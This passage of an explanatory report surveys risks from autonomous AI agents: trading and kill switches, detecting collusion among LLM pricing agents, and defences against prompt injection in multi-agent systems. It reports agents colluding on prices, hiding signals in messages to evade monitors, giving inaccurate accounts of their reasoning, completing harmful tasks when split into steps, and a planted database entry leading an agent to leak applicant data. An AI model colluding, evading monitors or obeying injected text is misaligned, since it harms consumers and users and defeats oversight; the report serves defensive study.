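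Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* said that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them. The July break-in at Hugging Face fits that description. The report also warned that shared technologies and providers were tying financial firms more closely together. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the committee considered agents acting for ordinary customers. If many savers' agents moved deposits in response to the same news, a bank would have less time to find the cash, even if every agent was doing what its owner wanted.

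These statements carry weight because the Bank has data that outsiders don't. But they describe what could happen, and the Bank has not reported a case in which AI agents caused a market to fall.

### How much trading do agents do now?

*Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders doubt agents will replace them soon, citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. In some markets, a large bond sale still depends on personal contacts. Traders have an obvious interest in believing they won't be replaced soon, but they also know what their firms currently allow software to do.

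Citing an industry review of AI in markets, Breeden said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Business Quarter reports that the FPC still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited.

Broader surveys can give a different impression. A Cambridge survey found that 52% of finance firms already used agentic AI, according to Seers's (2026) Reuters report on Breeden's speech. In the Bank and FCA survey, the figure was 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full. Business Quarter says these firms use agents to support human decisions, whereas Legal 500 says 80% is the share using agents for any purpose, mostly to support human decisions. Either way, the 80% figure includes many agents that cannot place an order.

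The survey's figures on autonomy are more useful. Business Quarter reports that 46% of firms had agents that could act within set restrictions and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covers financial services generally, so even an agent that acts alone may be handling customer complaints rather than trading. The figures also describe only the firms that took part.

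The number of firms using agents may be a poor measure of the danger to markets. One fund manager's program started the selling in 2010, and one missed server caused Knight's losses. A few large funds could matter more than hundreds of banks that use agents to summarise documents. Breeden also warned that the current pattern could change quickly, and firms already have the connections they would need. A firm may be able to turn a research agent into a trading agent just by giving it permission to send orders.

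### Would a kill switch help?

Breeden asked whether markets need new guardrails for AI, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty models caused a meltdown. A circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone when prices move too far, while a kill switch normally cuts off one firm or program regardless of prices. The Bank is still considering the idea and has not said how it would work.

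The incidents above offer some support for pausing trading or cutting off a faulty system. A five-second pause was enough to interrupt the selling of E-minis in 2010. Knight lost money for 45 minutes partly because nobody cut its system off. The false White House report fooled the market only briefly, so a short halt would have given people time to check it.

A trading pause works less well if the agents come back with the same orders. In the 2010 flash crash, a pause gave buyers time to return, because many had only withdrawn from the market. Agents that had all decided to sell because of the same news would probably make the same decision 15 minutes later, unless people used the pause to correct the error or change the agents' instructions.

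Traders may also sell sooner if they expect a halt. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The breaker closed the market on two of its first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended it. Many observers blamed investors who rushed to sell before trading stopped. AI agents that can read the rules and plan ahead might do the same, even faster.

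Switching off only the AI agents would avoid closing the whole market, but exchanges would have to know which orders came from agents. An order identifies the firm that sent it, but not necessarily whether a person, an older program or a language model made the decision. Some of the agents might also be buying, and switching them off could cause a shortage of buyers like the one that made share prices collapse when automated trading firms withdrew in 2010. An agent switched off halfway through a trade might leave its owner with a large risk that the second half was meant to cover.

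*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests a related power. Authorities would prepare in advance to deny agents financial services in high-risk situations, and a central bank might hold this power where financial stability was at stake. The post favours giving agents access that authorities can withdraw, and easing the controls later if fears about agents prove overstated.

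Any switch that halts trading automatically could become a target. Someone who had bet on a falling market might plant false information to make agents sell, knowing that the halt would trap other investors. Having a person decide whether to halt trading would make that harder, but the person might have only a few minutes, since the 2010 fall in E-mini futures took less than five.

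## How can collusion among agents be detected and discouraged?

An investigator can't tell from simultaneous price increases alone whether pricing agents are colluding. Suppose two hotels in Lisbon raise their prices on the same afternoon. Their agents may have settled into tacit collusion, but they may instead run the same model, which produces similar prices from similar data, or both may have read that a large conference is coming to the city.

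The right remedy depends on why agents behave alike. Fining hotels for raising prices when a conference is in town would punish ordinary business, and a ban on collusion would not stop two agents from acting alike because they share a model.

### Collusion, a shared model or the same news?

An investigator can begin by estimating how much of the similarity in prices is explained by public information. If prices still move together after allowing for the season, costs and local events, public information is probably not the whole explanation. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) warns that changes in demand or remaining capacity are hard to tell apart from strategic pricing. For example, a hotel with three rooms left has good reason to charge more, but outsiders rarely know how many are left.

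*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents bid alike for reasons that the information available to them doesn't explain. Twenty models from 19 developers bid in simulated auctions, each under three different prompts and with no communication. The researchers predicted each bid from the information the agents had, then compared the prediction errors between agents. The errors had an average correlation of 0.053 (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.078) between agents that ran the same model, and 0.0001 between agents that ran different models. Sharing a model can therefore make agents bid alike even when their instructions differ, though the effect was small and varied between developers.

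Similar bids can hurt a seller even if nobody colludes. If two bidders are each equally likely to bid anything from €0 to €100, the higher bid averages about €67 when they bid independently but only €50 when they always bid the same. Each bidder's own bids follow the same distribution in both cases, so a test that examines one bidder at a time cannot detect the difference. If the correlation between the bids were 0.053, the seller would lose far less.

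Researchers can separate built-in similarity from deliberate coordination by changing what the agents stand to gain. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a city. Some had to give any valid answer, some to match another player, and some to differ. When rewarded for matching, copies of the same model matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. When rewarded for differing, they still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. The fall from 72% to 27% shows that the models adjusted to the incentive, but much of the remaining 27% is similarity they failed to avoid.

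An investigator who can rerun pricing agents could make similar comparisons.

| Change | If news is the cause | If a shared model is the cause | If collusion is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow for public information on demand and costs | Most of the similarity disappears | Some remains | Some remains |
| Move one agent to a different model | Little changes | Similarity falls | Similarity may fall or persist |
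| Give an agent a rival whose prices never respond | Little changes | Little changes | High prices should fade as the agent learns that it can undercut |
| Force one agent to cut its price | The rival responds as a competitor would | The rival responds as a competitor would | The rival may cut sharply, then return to the high price |

Changing the model is the least reliable of these tests. In experiments by Ballestero and colleagues, pairing different models lowered agreement even when the models were trying to match, so a fall in similarity after a change of model does not rule out deliberate matching.

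Collusion is also harder to detect in real markets because honest firms may already behave alike. Xu and colleagues studied 24 days of auctions on Ethereum, a blockchain, in which 39 specialist bidders competed to assemble the next block of transactions. Many apparently lawful pairs bid so similarly that a test limited to 5% false positives would have to ignore correlations below a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81. The threshold depended on how strictly the researchers removed pairs that seemed to share an operator. More data barely lowered it, because the similarity was real and not a sampling error. These bidders don't run language models, but the result shows how much innocent similarity a test may have to tolerate.

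Some of the pairs with the most similar bids were two identities of one firm, which is lawful. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators count independent decision-makers instead of trying to prove collusion from similar bids. A regulator could act on evidence of market concentration without knowing why any two bids were alike. On one day, grouping 40 bidding identities into 23 operators more than tripled a standard measure of that concentration.

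### Evidence from prices and profits

High prices and profits are the most direct evidence of harm, but an investigator can't tell whether they are too high without knowing what they would have been under competition. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) suggests that market prices alone may be enough to detect collusion between simple learning programs, because the patterns in two sellers' prices can show whether each firm configured its program in its own best interest. This method requires knowing what kind of program the sellers use, and it may not work for language models.

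Other proposals need more access. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) contrasts two approaches. Harrington proposed in 2018 to examine pricing code and test it in use, while Hartline and colleagues developed a statistical test that works from a program's output. Their test checks whether a seller could have earned more by consistently replacing some of its prices with others. In the earlier hotel example, a hotel that kept its price high and earned €10,000 a week would fail, because it would have earned €18,000 by undercutting its rival. A seller that was bad at pricing but not colluding could also fail. Xu and colleagues also found that the test can miss similar bidding, because honest bidders make mistakes that are just as costly.

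A seller that follows a rival's price cut may be punishing the rival or simply competing. In Garra's experiments with DeepSeek-V3.1, agents followed their rivals under both the prompt that produced high prices and the one that produced low prices. Under each prompt, an agent was estimated to eventually match about 95% of a lasting price cut. A test based on following alone would therefore have flagged both groups. Stronger evidence of punishment would be a cut too deep to be profitable in itself, followed by a return to the old price.

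### Evidence from messages

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether a language model could find collusion by reading sellers' messages. Each simulated market had three sellers and three buyers and ran for ten rounds. When the monitoring model read only the messages of one seller in the colluding pair, it reported no collusion in any of the 50 markets. When it read every seller's messages, it reported collusion in nine of the ten markets where nobody had been told to collude.

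Those nine may not all be mistakes. The sellers in them talked openly about minimum prices, and Agrawal and colleagues had already found that sellers in the same kind of market ask for higher prices when they can exchange messages. Denamganaï classed a market as honest based on the agents' instructions, which doesn't guarantee that they competed.

Agents can also hide signals in text that reads like ordinary conversation, so a monitor that checks only the messages may be unable to detect them.

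Denamganaï instead proposes testing how the recipient behaves. Software rewords a message without changing its meaning, then reruns the recipient's decision with the new wording. It does the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the recipient's model that has the same role and public history but none of the private instructions or notes. If the rewording changes the recipient's decision but not the outsider's, the two sellers probably share a private code.

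The score is the change in the partner's behaviour minus the change in the outsider's. If the partner lowers its price in eight of ten replays of the original message but only two of ten replays of the reworded one, its behaviour has changed by 0.6. If the outsider lowers its price in three of ten replays of each message, the score is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. Denamganaï also subtracts the variation that appears when the same message is replayed.

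| Type of market | Score (95% interval) | Flagged by the monitor that read every message |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to collude | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, plans stated openly | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus and private code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
| Private code, with stated plans that agree with it | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 9 of 10 |
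| Private code, with stated plans that contradict it | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 9 of 10 |

The last two rows describe different rounds of the same ten markets. The test very clearly separated markets with a code from those without one, but each score averages 40 decisions from ten markets, so these results don't give the error rate an investigator could expect when testing a single market.

The conditions were also favourable to the test. Denamganaï gave the sellers the code, scripted the messages that carried it and used one model throughout. The agents didn't know about the test. A code carried by a message's meaning would survive the rewording, and an outsider running the same model might understand a convention the model learned in training. The test also can't detect sellers that collude by watching prices, since they have no messages to reword. To use the test, an authority would need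 the firms' logs and a way to rerun their agents.

### Evidence from stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they choose a price, and this reasoning might reveal their intentions. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared the reasoning of nine models with their pricing over 300 rounds. It scored collusion with the profit-gain index, where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit.

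Two comparisons tested whether the models' words matched their behaviour. The first tested whether the factors a model mentioned, such as its rival's price, were the ones that statistically predicted its own prices. The second tested whether a model described itself as competitive or cooperative as often as it behaved that way.

| Model | Collusion with two sellers | Collusion with three sellers | Match between stated and actual factors (1 is perfect) | Mismatch between stated and actual stance (0 is none) |
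|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Five other open models | −2.20 to −0.30 | −1.57 to −0.55 (four models) | 0.67 to 0.86 | 0.33 to 0.46 |

The two columns on reasoning come from the markets with two sellers. GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of what drove its prices and still earned well above the competitive profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded most and gave a much less accurate account, but it was fairly open about cooperating. Across the nine models, Lee and Park found no significant relationship between collusion and the accuracy of these accounts. They conclude that authorities can't rely on stated reasoning alone and should mainly audit prices.

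The study makes a good case against treating accurate reasoning as a sign of innocence, but it offers less evidence on whether a person reading the reasoning would notice collusion. Lee and Park write that a regulator could have identified the Claude models' coordination from their reasoning. None of the open models used cooperative language, and most earned less than the competitive profit, so a simple search for such language might have worked reasonably well here.

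Their measure of behaviour could also miss successful collusion. It classed a price as cooperative if it was higher than the rival's last price and neutral if it was about the same, so two sellers that both stayed at the monopoly price would count as neutral. Agents might also write differently if they expected a regulator to read their reasoning. Lee and Park suggest testing how an agent responds to hypothetical moves by its rival. Investigators could then compare its behaviour with its explanation, though an agent that recognised the test might adapt.

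### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. Of 1,000 markets, suppose that 20 collude. A test with 90% sensitivity flags 18 of them and misses two. If its specificity is 95%, it correctly clears 95% of the other 980 markets but flags the remaining 49. The investigator has 67 flagged markets, of which 18 are real cases:

18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27%

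Raising sensitivity to 100% would catch only two more cases of collusion. Raising specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms to about ten, so nearly two-thirds of the flagged markets would involve real collusion.

A second test can help if it makes different mistakes. If the two tests' errors are independent, applying another test of the same accuracy to the 67 markets would leave about 16 real cases and two or three false ones. Two tests based on similar prices could both misjudge hotels that share a model, so it would be better to follow a price test with a forced price cut or a search of the agents' messages.

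### Warnings, penalties and an extra seller

Garra also tested three remedies on pairs of agents, using both the profit prompt and the undercutting prompt. One warned the agents in the prompt that the market was monitored, another deducted a penalty from profits, and the third added a seller that set random prices around the competitive level.

The penalty grew with the total amount each firm had overcharged and with the chance of detection, which rose with the market price. The agents weren't told the formula and saw only their profit after the penalty. Garra's index works like the profit-gain index but compares prices instead of profits.

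| Remedy | Index with the profit prompt | Runs above the competitive price | Index with the undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | −0.04 |
| Penalty | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | −0.09 |
| Extra seller | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | −0.57 |

The penalty brought prices close to the competitive level, and a search of the agents' plans found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. The extra seller had the largest effect, even after Garra lowered the benchmark to allow for it. But that seller competed for customers as well as disrupting coordination. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the experiment used one model and only seven runs per condition.

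### Published rules and escalating fines

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested remedies on a larger scale in their markets, where two firms can collude by dividing the products between them. They did 90 runs under each of three conditions: no controls, a prompt that prohibited collusion, and published rules with automatic sanctions.

In the market with sanctions, ordinary software checked for signs of collusion, such as firms changing output together or dividing the products between them. It could issue a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms that returned to more competitive behaviour could earn credits that reduced their penalties.

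Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without controls, 44% with the prohibition and 5.6% with sanctions. On a scale from 0 to 4, average collusion was 3.10, 3.02 and 1.82 respectively. The prohibition had no reliable effect, and average collusion with GPT-5 Mini was higher when the prohibition was in place than when it wasn't. Sanctions reduced the average in all six combinations of models. The system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and only 12 suspensions across the 90 runs.

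These results probably overstate the gain in competition. The software fined firms for concentrating production, and the researchers used concentration to measure collusion, so agents could appear less collusive by avoiding the pattern that triggered fines. Total profit fell by 16%, but the fines accounted for some of that drop. Agents under sanctions also received a notice every round, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices.

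Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition under which sanctions should deter a firm that cares only about profit:

chance of a sanction × cost of the sanction ≥ extra profit from collusion

Colluding earned each hotel in the earlier example €6,000 more a week than competing. If a colluding hotel has a 30% chance of being sanctioned each week, the sanction has to cost it at least €20,000 to cancel out that gain on average.

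### Would these measures work in a real market?

False alarms make such a sanction expensive for honest firms. If a test wrongly flags 5% of honest hotels each week and each flagged hotel is automatically fined €20,000, an honest hotel loses an average of €1,000 a week, a quarter of the €4,000 weekly profit it would make under competition. A human review before each fine would reduce that loss but sacrifice some of the speed that makes automatic sanctions attractive.

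In a simulation, the researcher also knows the competitive price, on which Garra's penalty depends. A real authority would have to estimate that price from costs and demand that firms may keep confidential. If the authority estimated the competitive price of a room at €100 when higher wages had raised it to €110, honest hotels would pay a penalty every night.

Firms can adjust their behavior to just meet a published threshold. In their experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues made a concentration score of 0.65 or less one condition for relief from penalties. Two firms could meet that condition while splitting the market for each product about 77% to 23%. The researchers acknowledge that agents might exploit fixed thresholds.

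Adding a seller would be harder still, because a real seller needs to make a profit and may also learn to keep prices high. When a third seller joined in Lee and Park's study, the profits of the three most collusive models moved closer to the competitive level but stayed above it.

An online marketplace might be better placed than a public authority to try these measures, since it sees every price and can suspend sellers. But if it earns a commission on each sale, it may gain from higher prices.

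Restricting what agents can see would avoid the need to prove collusion. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* finds that when sellers change prices at different times, collusion depends strongly on the information their programs use. Keppo and colleagues' experiment with limited price histories also suggests this. An inspector could check compliance by examining a firm's software. Xu and colleagues suggest regulating the randomness of a model's output as well, because raising it made agents that shared a model less similar. Either change could make honest agents worse at their jobs. For example, a hotel whose agent can't see that a rival has cut its price may be slow to lower its own.

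## Which system designs and defences limit the damage?

Restricting what agents can see may stop rivals from colluding and can also protect a company's own agents from attackers. An agent that reads email but has no payment tool can't send money, even if a malicious email misleads it. But giving the payment tool to a second agent creates a handoff, which can lose track of where an instruction came from or drop a spending limit. A team of agents therefore isn't necessarily safer than one agent that does everything.

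### Removing the link between agents

Yang and colleagues recommend running the same attack with and without the link between agents. Suppose one agent reads invoices, another pays them, and a malicious email causes a wrong payment in 30 of 100 runs. The developer then sends the same email to a single agent that uses the same model and has both agents' tools, and counts the wrong payments again.

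| Wrong payments without the link | What this suggests | What to fix |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 | The team inherited the weakness from its agents | The model or its permissions |
| 10 | The handoff made an existing weakness worse | The handoff, then the model |
| None | The harm arises only when the agents work together | The way their work is combined |
| No meaningful comparison, as with a rigged vote | The harm is a relation between agents | Keep the agents and vary the relation, such as who may vote |

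The count could also rise, because interaction sometimes lowers the risk. The single agent needs the same permissions and number of attempts, or the result may reflect differences in those instead of the link.

Researchers seldom run this test. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations, of which 21 covered harms that a single agent could also suffer, but only six of the 21 included a single agent for comparison. Some of the 44 covered both kinds of harm, and 36 covered harms with no single-agent equivalent. Only 12 of the 36 varied the relation between the agents.

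### Does dividing the work make a system safer?

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 designs by giving each the same harmful requests from a malicious user. The agents worked in a web browser, wrote code or operated a desktop computer. In some designs, an orchestrator passed work to one executor or to specialists that each had only some of the tools. In a chain, each specialist passed its output to the next, and in a mesh, they all communicated directly with one another. The main tests used GPT-4o.

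| Design | Browser: harmful tasks completed | Browser: ordinary tasks completed | Code: harmful | Code: ordinary | Desktop: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and one executor | 5.0% | 83.3% | 14.4% | 60.0% | 2.3% |
| Orchestrator and two specialists | 38.0% | 95.2% | 25.6% | 42.0% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and four specialists | 31.0% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 48.0% | 9.1% |
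| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 95.2% | 42.5% | 56.0% | 15.9% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7.0% | 81.0% | 20.6% | 54.0% | 13.6% |

Splitting browser work between two specialists nearly quadrupled the share of harmful tasks completed, while performance on ordinary tasks rose slightly. A developer who tested only ordinary tasks might have chosen the more dangerous design. Hagag and colleagues think the specialists missed the harm because each saw only a small step, such as filling in a field. Refusals at the planning stage also fell, from 75% with one agent to 40%. A mesh design, in which every agent saw the whole request, completed fewer harmful tasks than the single agent, but also fewer ordinary ones.

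The chain was the most dangerous design for code. Its stages ran from design to testing, so a harmful request may have looked like a normal specification by the time it reached the agent that wrote the code. The desktop results are weaker evidence because there were only 44 harmful tasks, so the rise from 4.5% to 15.9% is only five more tasks, and because the agents completed almost none of the ordinary tasks.

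Letting agents see one another's work did not reliably help. When Hagag and colleagues tested this in six combinations of environment and layout, harmful completions fell steadily in one, rose in two and showed no clear trend in three.

The model mattered at least as much as the design. GPT-5.4 completed no more than 3% of harmful browser tasks in any design and none of the harmful coding tasks, whereas Qwen3-VL completed 9% on its own and 40% with two specialists. These rates don't apply to prompt injection. A model can recognise and refuse a harmful request from a user, but a planted request to pay an invoice may look like ordinary business. The study did not test filters or monitors.

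### When a vote among agents helps

A company could have several agents check each decision and act only if enough of them agree. If trusted software collects one yes-or-no vote from each of seven agents, four honest agents can outvote three malicious ones. Without trusted software to count the votes, the agents have to reach agreement by exchanging messages, and a malicious agent can tell different agents different things or never reply.

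Classical fault tolerance, the theory of how computers agree when some of them fail, requires fewer than one-third of the members to be faulty in this case. Suppose *f* of *n* agents are faulty. The others can't wait for more than *n* − *f* replies, because the faulty agents may stay silent. But the missing replies might instead come from honest agents that are slow, so as many as *f* of the replies received could be false. The honest replies have to outnumber the false ones:

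n − 2f > f, so f < n/3

If two of seven agents are faulty, any five replies include at least three from honest agents, but if three are faulty, four replies might include only one from an honest agent. Seven agents can therefore tolerate two faulty members, and tolerating three takes ten agents. This calculation assumes a fixed group. An attacker who controls two of the seven agents and adds three more holds half the votes.

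Even a group within this limit can make a bad decision if its honest members share a weakness. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of errors, and any one of them can block a payment. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.1% of errors (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the reviewers are three copies of one model, they may all miss the same errors, and the group could then miss as many as 10%.

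Actual systems will often fall between these two cases. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot they all share and the rest are independent, about 5% of errors get past all three. Adding more copies hardly changes that figure, because every copy has the same blind spot. An attacker who can test wording on one copy can also look for text that fools them all.

Extra reviewers also block some useful work. If each wrongly blocks 5% of good payments and their mistakes are independent, together they block about 14%. Requiring two objections to block a payment would reduce false alarms, but it would let through 2.8% of errors instead of 0.1%, even with independent reviewers.

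### Filters for malicious messages

A filter scans incoming text and removes or blocks anything that looks like a planted instruction. A developer can put one in front of an agent that reads web pages, or between agents, without redesigning the system. But the filter has to recognise malicious text in any wording, even after an honest agent has reworded it.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on single agents. They used a fixed attack and one that a language model revised over six rounds, based only on which attempts had succeeded. On GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let 28% of the revised ones succeed. With another filter, DataFilter, the success rate rose from 12.6% for fixed attacks to 33.4% for revised ones. They also cite work in which attackers with much more computing power and full knowledge of the defences succeeded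 more than 90% of the time against many published designs.

PIGuard and a third filter, ProtectAI, also cut the completion rate for ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half, because they removed text the agent needed. Vague requests were the hardest to protect. When users told the agent to do whatever a document asked, revised attacks got past PIGuard 54% of the time, compared with 17% when users specified the action and all its details. If a user asks the agent to follow a to-do list, a malicious entry can look like any other item on it.

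Filters are still worth having where they are inexpensive, because they stop careless attackers. But the test gives little reason to let a filter decide whether money leaves an account.

### Tracking where information came from

Provenance tracking records where each piece of data came from and checks that record before a sensitive action. Software can then refuse to send money to an account whose number came from an email, without assessing whether the email looks suspicious.

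ROPE, one of the defences in Ma and colleagues' comparison, lets an agent use a sensitive value only if the software can trace that value to the user. For every type of request, both the fixed and the revised attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time, and ROPE lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by at most seven percentage points. Several of the researchers also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be more persuasive.

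This approach relies on the software that keeps the labels and on every tool and agent that passes them along. Labels can also miss indirect influence. Suppose a program marks an invoice as urgent whenever the accompanying email contains the word "overdue". The software may label the word "urgent" as trusted because it came from the program, even though the email's sender controlled whether it appeared. A record of origin also doesn't show that a trusted source is right or that its information is current.

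### Keeping untrusted text away from the choice of actions

CaMeL, a design for single agents, goes further by separating planning from reading untrusted material. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, one model receives the user's request and writes the plan, while a second reads the untrusted material but has no tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where data came from, and checks a security policy before each tool call. Untrusted material, such as an email, can fill in a value or determine which planned step comes next, but it can't add a step.

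Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that this protection can fail even when every agent in a team uses it. They asked an orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The orchestrator got the data from a database agent and never showed it to its own planner, but it then put the summary into its instruction to a notification agent, whose planner trusted the orchestrator's instructions. A malicious entry in the database therefore became part of a trusted instruction, and the notification agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

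The researchers prove that the problem arises in any team where one agent calls another as a tool, at least one tool returns untrusted data, and users can ask agents to pass results along. In such a team, some legitimate request will put untrusted data into another agent's instructions. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction and data. The receiving agent's planner sees the instruction, which can't contain anything derived from a tool. The data travels separately with a record of its origin.

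Tests of multi-CaMeL used 949 attack cases for each model on a team version of AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks.

| Protection | GPT-4.1: attacks that succeeded | GPT-4.1: ordinary tasks completed | GPT-5.5: attacks that succeeded | GPT-5.5: ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% | 78.4% | 0.0% | 86.6% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.5% | 38.1% | 0.0% | 73.2% |
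| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 24.7% | 0.0% | 66.0% |

Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. Moving from per-agent CaMeL to multi-CaMeL stopped only about nine more attacks out of 4,745, and GPT-4.1 completed a third fewer tasks. The comparison probably understates multi-CaMeL's benefit, because the attacks were fixed and none targeted the handoff. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn against reading GPT-5.5's zero attack success rate as immunity, since stronger attackers have succeeded against every leading model in other tests.

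Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 34 of 41 defences couldn't handle tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads, and 33 needed extra computation. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) argues that current benchmarks can't fairly compare designs that fix the plan in advance with other designs, because a fixed plan makes the attack pointless in some tasks and removes information the agent needs in others.

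In Ma and colleagues' test, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of five models it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed. If CaMeL's policies are correct, rewording an attack shouldn't defeat it. However, it has to trust the software that runs the plan, the user's request and the tool descriptions. Tool descriptions are a weak point when the tool is another company's agent, because that company writes the description. Multi-CaMeL covers only teams arranged as a tree, with each agent taking instructions from one parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared memory and direct conversation between equals to future work.

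### Isolation and limited permissions

Isolation limits what a compromised agent can reach. Jing and colleagues suggest that giving agents separate memories and privileges may stay effective longer than general prompt filters. Reducing the number of connections also helps. Seven agents that can all contact one another have 21 links to protect, and routing all communication through one of them reduces that to six. But an attacker who takes over that central agent can reach all the others.

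Progent, another defence in Ma and colleagues' comparison, restricts an agent to the tool calls that a policy allows for the user's request. On GPT-4o-mini, revised attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time with Progent and 52.4% with no defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent on a weaker model with a hand-written attack tailored to the defence. That attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack.

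The two studies differ on how much the defence reduces task completion. Ma and colleagues found that Progent lowered completion of ordinary tasks by at most seven points. In *Adaptive Evaluation*, completion fell from 47.5% to 20.8% on the messaging service Slack and from 56.3% to 28.5% on office tasks, and runs needed about 15 times as many model calls. The weaker model and the fact that the second study measured performance during attacks may each explain part of the gap. A company would have to measure these effects on its own tasks.

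Whoever writes the policy has to get it right, and if a model updates the policy during a task, an attacker may be able to influence the model. Isolation can also fail if the agents still share something, such as the software store that OpenAI's test agents used to post messages to one another.

### Watching the whole message graph

A monitor with access to every message can build a graph with agents as points and messages as lines, then search it for patterns no single agent could notice. *CatchBench* (2026) describes three such systems. G-Safeguard looks for malicious agents in the pattern of interactions, GUARDIAN reconstructs how the graph changes over time, and SentinelAgent adds a language model that reviews the activity.

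Some monitors are more specialised. *INFA-Guard* (2026) distinguishes agents that start an attack from those that were only infected by it, so that an operator can silence the attackers and restore the infected agents. *GroupGuard* (2026) looks for false consensus, in which a few agents keep endorsing one another and pressure the rest. This could help protect a vote, but honest agents that have found the right answer may also endorse one another strongly.

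A monitor needs complete and truthful logs, and it is a tempting target because it sees everything. According to Yang and colleagues, a monitor that covers the whole system often has to rely on coarse records, while one attached to a single agent sees more detail but less of the attack's path. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) points out that graph methods often assume agents act in coordinated rounds, but many real agents work whenever a task arrives. It proposes comparing each agent's internal activity with its normal pattern instead. This requires access to the model, so it can't be used on most agents run by other companies.

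Tests of graph monitors mostly use attackers that the researchers inserted, so they don't show how well a monitor would find an attacker who sends few messages and imitates normal traffic. *CatchBench* notes that the tests also don't focus on innocent faults, such as out-of-date information. A review of the full record after a run, such as the audit by Laws and colleagues, comes too late to stop a payment.

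Monitoring disrupts useful work mainly through false alarms. If a team exchanges 10,000 messages a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, someone must investigate ten harmless messages every day. The monitor could do more damage than most attackers if each alarm automatically disconnects an agent, and it achieves nothing if people ignore the alarms.

### Recovery after an attack

Blocking a malicious email doesn't undo what agents have already done because of it. Yang and colleagues describe recovery as finding everything derived from the attack, revoking the authority it gained, repairing stored data, and checking that the system is secure again. They consider recovery neglected because studies test prevention and containment more directly.

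Their audit suggests why, since only one of the 20 evaluations that recorded full runs explicitly mapped which message led to which file or action. Of the 44 evaluations, 42 also used a fixed group of agents, so there were no newly started agents to find. The gap extends beyond agent teams. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to roll back changes.

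Deleting a contaminated memory can leave its content in search indexes and copies (*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, 2026). A rollback can cover only the data derived from that memory that someone has found (*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, 2026). A company that can't trace that data may have to restore everything to its state before the attack, losing good work done since.

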